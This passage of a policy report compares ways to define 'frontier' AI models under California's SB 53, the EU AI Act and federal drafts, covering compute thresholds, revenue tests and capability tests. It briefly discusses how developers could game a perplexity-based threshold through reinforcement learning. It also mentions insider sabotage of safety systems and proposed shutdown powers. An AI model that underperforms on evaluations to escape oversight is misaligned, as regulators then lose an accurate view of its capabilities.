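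The EU can also cover a model below its threshold without changing the threshold. The committee's September analysis quotes Bommasani and colleagues, who explain that regulators can consider other evidence, including test results and the number of users, and that a scientific panel can alert them to risky models below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, for example, is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. The EU has a procedure for considering such a model individually, whereas California would have to change its definition to cover it.

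A new California bill would allow a different compute limit to be adjusted much faster. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported in December that Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker had introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would cap the share of computing power that the largest laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build more capable AI. The state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. The bill would not let the office change SB 53's 10^26 threshold, but it shows that some California officials are now willing to let an agency change a compute limit without a vote.

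| Rule | Who can change the number | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency, yearly, with board approval | The $100 million cost test stays |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney General, yearly, by regulation | No extension to small developers or those far behind the frontier |
| SB 53 as enacted | Legislature, by statute | The department can only advise |
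| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or Council can object |
| Bonta–Becker bill (proposed) | Office of Emergency Services, quarterly | Covers only caps on self-improvement |

Other states' laws complicate changing California's threshold. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI laws. If California changed its threshold alone, the three would no longer share the 10^26 figure. Section 22757.14 directs the department to consider federal and international thresholds but doesn't mention those of other states.

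### The first review

The California Department of Technology collected input through an online form with a field for each of the three definitions, and said it would review only input submitted there before June 1, 2026. Later developments can affect the first report only if the department considers them on its own initiative.

On the form, the department also told people not to submit confidential or proprietary information, and warned that it might publish responses under the submitters' names. This makes the process open but excludes some of the most useful evidence. Section 22757.14 gives the department no power to demand training compute figures from developers. Unless developers volunteer them some other way, the department will have to judge the threshold from the same outside estimates as everyone else.

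The department may also lack the relevant expertise. It is an established agency, although the Reason Foundation calls it newly created, and its existing job, according to the committee's September analysis, is to approve and oversee the state's information technology projects. Judging how fast AI training is becoming more efficient is very different work. Arnold and Bernardo had warned that state agencies might lack the capacity to update definitions well, and recommended giving whoever did the job adequate resources and access to experts.

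A California register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first report as due on January 1, 2027, with yearly deadlines after that and no end date. In August 2026, it showed no report filed.

The report will go to a new Legislature. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the 2026 session ended with Newsom's September 30 signing deadline. Newsom leaves office in January. OpenAI asked for an amendment to SB 53 in August 2026, but its request concerned models still in training, not the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

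That choice may soon matter more. On November 18, 2026, the Government Operations Agency, the department's parent agency, published separate recommendations for much stronger AI rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists among them baseline standards for all AI companies, mandatory independent testing and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. Standards that applied to every AI company would not need a compute threshold. But if legislators limit the more demanding duties to frontier developers as SB 53 defines them, a threshold that is too low could subject harmless models to mandatory testing, and one that is too high could leave a dangerous model exempt from shutdown orders.

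## Which definition would age better?

Under Section 22757.14 of SB 53, the Department of Technology must judge any replacement definition by considering whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify the result. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes closely matching criteria from the report for Governor Newsom: "determination time, measurability, and external verifiability."

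A definition can meet all three criteria and still be useless. A law covering every developer whose name begins with A would be predictable, simple and easy to verify. Arnold and Bernardo therefore recommended adding other criteria, including how closely a measure tracks risk, how hard it is to evade and whether it stays accurate over time.

The table applies the statute's criteria to the main options. Its last column shows whether each option corrects over-inclusion (covering models that no longer need attention) or under-inclusion (missing models that do need it).

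| Definition | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders verify it? | Error it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher fixed compute number | Yes | Yes | Roughly, from estimates | Over-inclusion, for a while |
| Lower fixed compute number | Yes | Yes | Roughly, from estimates | Under-inclusion, for a while |
| Share of the largest training run | Only if the state sets the line in advance | Fairly | Poorly | Over-inclusion |
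| Effective compute | Roughly | No | Poorly | Under-inclusion |
| Developer's revenue | Yes | Fairly | Yes, if its accounts are public | Over-inclusion of small companies |
| Developer's AI spending | Mostly | Less so | Poorly | Under-inclusion at large companies |
| Capability tests | No | No | Only with access to the model | Both |
| Compute plus capability evidence | Mostly | In clear cases | Partly | Both |

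### Moving the compute line

A new fixed number would meet the statute's criteria as well as 10^26 does, but it would go out of date in the same way. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would offset only one year of efficiency gains at a tenfold annual rate, or about two years at a threefold rate, and it would cover more models that are behind the frontier. Raising it to 10^27 would offset about eighteen months of growth in the largest training runs, at Epoch AI's central rate of 4.6-fold a year, but it would miss more of the capable models trained with less compute.

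A relative threshold would move without new legislation. Suppose the law covered every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest known model. Starting from Grok 3 in February 2025 and applying Epoch AI's central growth rate, the line would move like this:

| Date | Largest training run (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Grok 3 covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
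| February 2026 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| February 2027 | 9.7 × 10^27 | 9.7 × 10^26 | No |

A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that from 2025 to 2028, 14 to 16 models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, while the number of models above any fixed compute threshold will keep growing.

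But a relative threshold would miss more of the models the law should cover. In February 2027, it would exempt a new model trained with 9 × 10^26 operations. Even if efficiency had improved only threefold a year, that model would match one trained with 8.1 × 10^27 operations in early 2025, about 18 times as many as Grok 3 used. A relative threshold suits a law about who is leading the field, but SB 53's duties concern catastrophic harm.

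It also makes it harder to determine early whether a training run will cross the threshold, because a rival's huge run could raise the threshold halfway through. The state could prevent this by publishing a figure each January for runs that start that year, but it would have to base the figure on outside estimates. Epoch AI's probable range for Claude Opus 4's training compute spans a factor of four, and a similar range for the largest model would make the threshold just as uncertain.

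Effective compute corrects the opposite error by multiplying a model's actual training compute by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations two years after that date has an effective compute of 5.7 × 10^25, below SB 53's threshold. If efficiency triples each year, the result is 1.8 × 10^26, and if it grows tenfold each year, the result is 2 × 10^27, both above the threshold. The model's legal status would therefore depend on a rate that researchers can't agree on. A regulator could measure each developer's own efficiency instead, but developers guard their training methods closely, and outsiders would have trouble checking the measurement.

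California came close to adopting something similar. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, the version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model whose developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. That second test would have kept the level of ability fixed while the compute needed to reach it fell. But no known model had passed 10^26 operations in 2024, so developers would have had to guess how well such a model would have performed.

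The Assembly replaced this alternative with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. According to the paper, this reversed how the bill guarded against going out of date. The performance test widened coverage because a model had to meet only one of the May tests, but the cost test narrowed it because the final bill required a model to meet both the compute and cost tests. A fixed cost requirement works like a compute threshold that rises as computing gets cheaper. It excludes ordinary models that are cheap to train without anyone having to amend the law, but it also excludes dangerous ones that are cheap to train.

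### Measuring the company

SB 53's $500 million revenue test limits the burden on small companies as training costs fall. It meets the early-determination criterion better than compute does, because a company knows last year's revenue before it starts this year's training run. Outsiders can check revenue against published accounts, though many AI companies are private. Amodei has said Anthropic supported the exemption to protect startups. He described SB 53 as applying only to the largest companies, but it also places lighter duties on every frontier developer.

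Revenue is a poor guide to what a company is building. A new laboratory that raised $3 billion and trained a model with 10^27 operations before selling anything would have only the lighter duties. A company whose revenue for the year passed $500 million in March 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. The revenue test can also be too broad, because SB 53 counts income from any business, which is the problem in Curl's Airbnb example.

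Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes to fix both problems. Its rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover the laboratory with no sales, and counting only AI revenue would exclude most companies like Airbnb. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation, unlike SB 53's. The definition would be less simple, though, because a search company would have to decide how much of its advertising revenue comes from AI, and outsiders could seldom check the answer.

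PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes an earlier Anthropic proposal that set the threshold at about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. The fivefold difference between the two revenue figures shows how little evidence supports any particular sum.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, which opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, objected to sorting developers by size, arguing that small firms can also build risky models. They have a point, since the harm a model can do doesn't depend on its developer's sales. The objection matters less while training above 10^26 operations costs tens of millions of dollars, and SB 53 partly addresses it by keeping basic duties for all frontier developers. But it will matter more as costs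 fall, because small developers don't have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

The working group that advised Newsom was also cautious about developer-level thresholds, and in its draft report it preferred compute thresholds combined with other measures. Arnold and Bernardo agreed, arguing that the special problems of foundation models come from the models rather than from their developers, which vary considerably.

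Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan take the opposite view in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, arguing for regulating companies instead of individual models. Some of the dangers they discuss aren't tied to any one model. For example, a company may mishandle new algorithmic secrets or fail to notice an insider sabotaging its internal safety systems. Regulation structured this way could impose either light or strict duties.

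Regulating companies also avoids some problems with counting compute. Suppose a company trains ten models with 5 × 10^25 operations each. None is a frontier model under SB 53, though the company has used five times the threshold compute in total. A test based on AI spending could cover the company however it divided that compute among models or between training and inference. Spending is therefore a durable way to identify the leading companies, but a spending test would not cover a small, efficient developer that copies them.

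### Measuring what a model can do

A capability test would measure the danger more directly, and cheaper training would not make it obsolete. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address. The federal center would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly.

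The main difficulty is timing, because some of SB 53's duties matter before release, including its protections for employees who report dangers and its summaries of risks from internal use. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that developers can't readily predict everything a frontier model will be able to do, and may not know even after training it. Outsiders would also need access to the model to verify a developer's results.

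A legal threshold based on test scores gives developers a reason to score badly. The risk is greatest when the threshold depends on a single measure, such as perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next)

If the probabilities a language model gives the correct next token average one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is attractive as a legal measure because it is a single number and developers can often forecast it before pre-training from the results of smaller runs.

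But perplexity would miss some gains in ability. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A developer close to a perplexity threshold could use its remaining compute for reinforcement learning and produce a more dangerous model that the law wouldn't cover. A varied set of tests for dangerous abilities would be harder to game than one number, but harder to administer.

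### Combining the tests

The EU's AI Act uses compute first and capability second. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The Center for Data Innovation notes that a developer can rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. When regulators consider designating a model below the threshold, they can also look at its parameters, training data, and estimated cost and energy use. They can consider its market reach too, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

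Developers therefore get an early answer in most cases, and regulators can correct mistakes in either direction. But the rebuttal is weak because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. A developer in 2028 could show that its model was well behind the frontier even if it matched the best model of 2026. If the 2026 model could help someone build a biological weapon, so could the newer one. A safer rule would require the developer to show that its model lacked specific dangerous abilities.

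Arnold and Bernardo also favor pairing compute with capability tests, and they suggest allowing exemptions after release. A regulator might drop some duties for a model that had been in use for months without materially contributing to a particular risk. Regulators could then ease the rules for old, harmless models above the threshold individually, without raising it.

A definition that combined a compute threshold near 10^25 FLOP, a revenue or spending test, and a way to add or remove individual models based on evidence of capability would age better than one that used any of these alone. Anthropic's framework has the first two parts and suggests that a capability threshold may become necessary as dangerous models take less compute to train. A capability test already looks necessary, since DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was below even 10^25. It would also have to apply regardless of a developer's size,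 or small companies with dangerous models would remain exempt. The combined definition would make the law more complicated and give officials more discretion. That may be too much for a law that mainly requires companies to publish reports, but it would be justified if the definition also triggered mandatory testing or shutdown orders.

### What lawmakers have chosen

So far, lawmakers have mostly matched California's definition. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, originally included a $100 million compute-cost test and a rule on distilled models. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the March 2026 amendments replaced both with California's wording. New York thereby gave up a safeguard against covering too many models (the cost test) and one against covering too few (the distillation rule). Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the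 U.S. House, also match California's definition.

A shared definition also repeats any mistake in every law that uses it. The agreement among states doesn't show that 10^26 is the right number. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, which is a separate question from where to set the threshold.

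Another federal draft, a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, appears to use a different threshold, 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, criticized the bill in October 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced his post, in which he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and warned that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley."

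Anthropic's own documents indirectly support the 10^25 figure, which appears in both its June framework and its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. Cimino also said that the draft's risk threshold came from California law, but he was probably referring to the definition of catastrophic risk, which the framework borrows from SB 53. The draft therefore likely uses 10^25, though the direct claim that it does comes from Sacks, an opponent of the bill.

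His warning about Silicon Valley depends on whether the draft also includes the framework's revenue and spending tests. If it does, a startup that trained a model above 10^25 FLOP would be exempt until it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

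Congress's choice of definition may matter more than any change California makes to its own. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that both Anthropic's draft and a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws where they govern frontier AI. Cimino has promised to revise Anthropic's wording on state laws. If either bill passed with that effect, California could no longer keep a model under SB 53's frontier rules by changing the 10^26 threshold.
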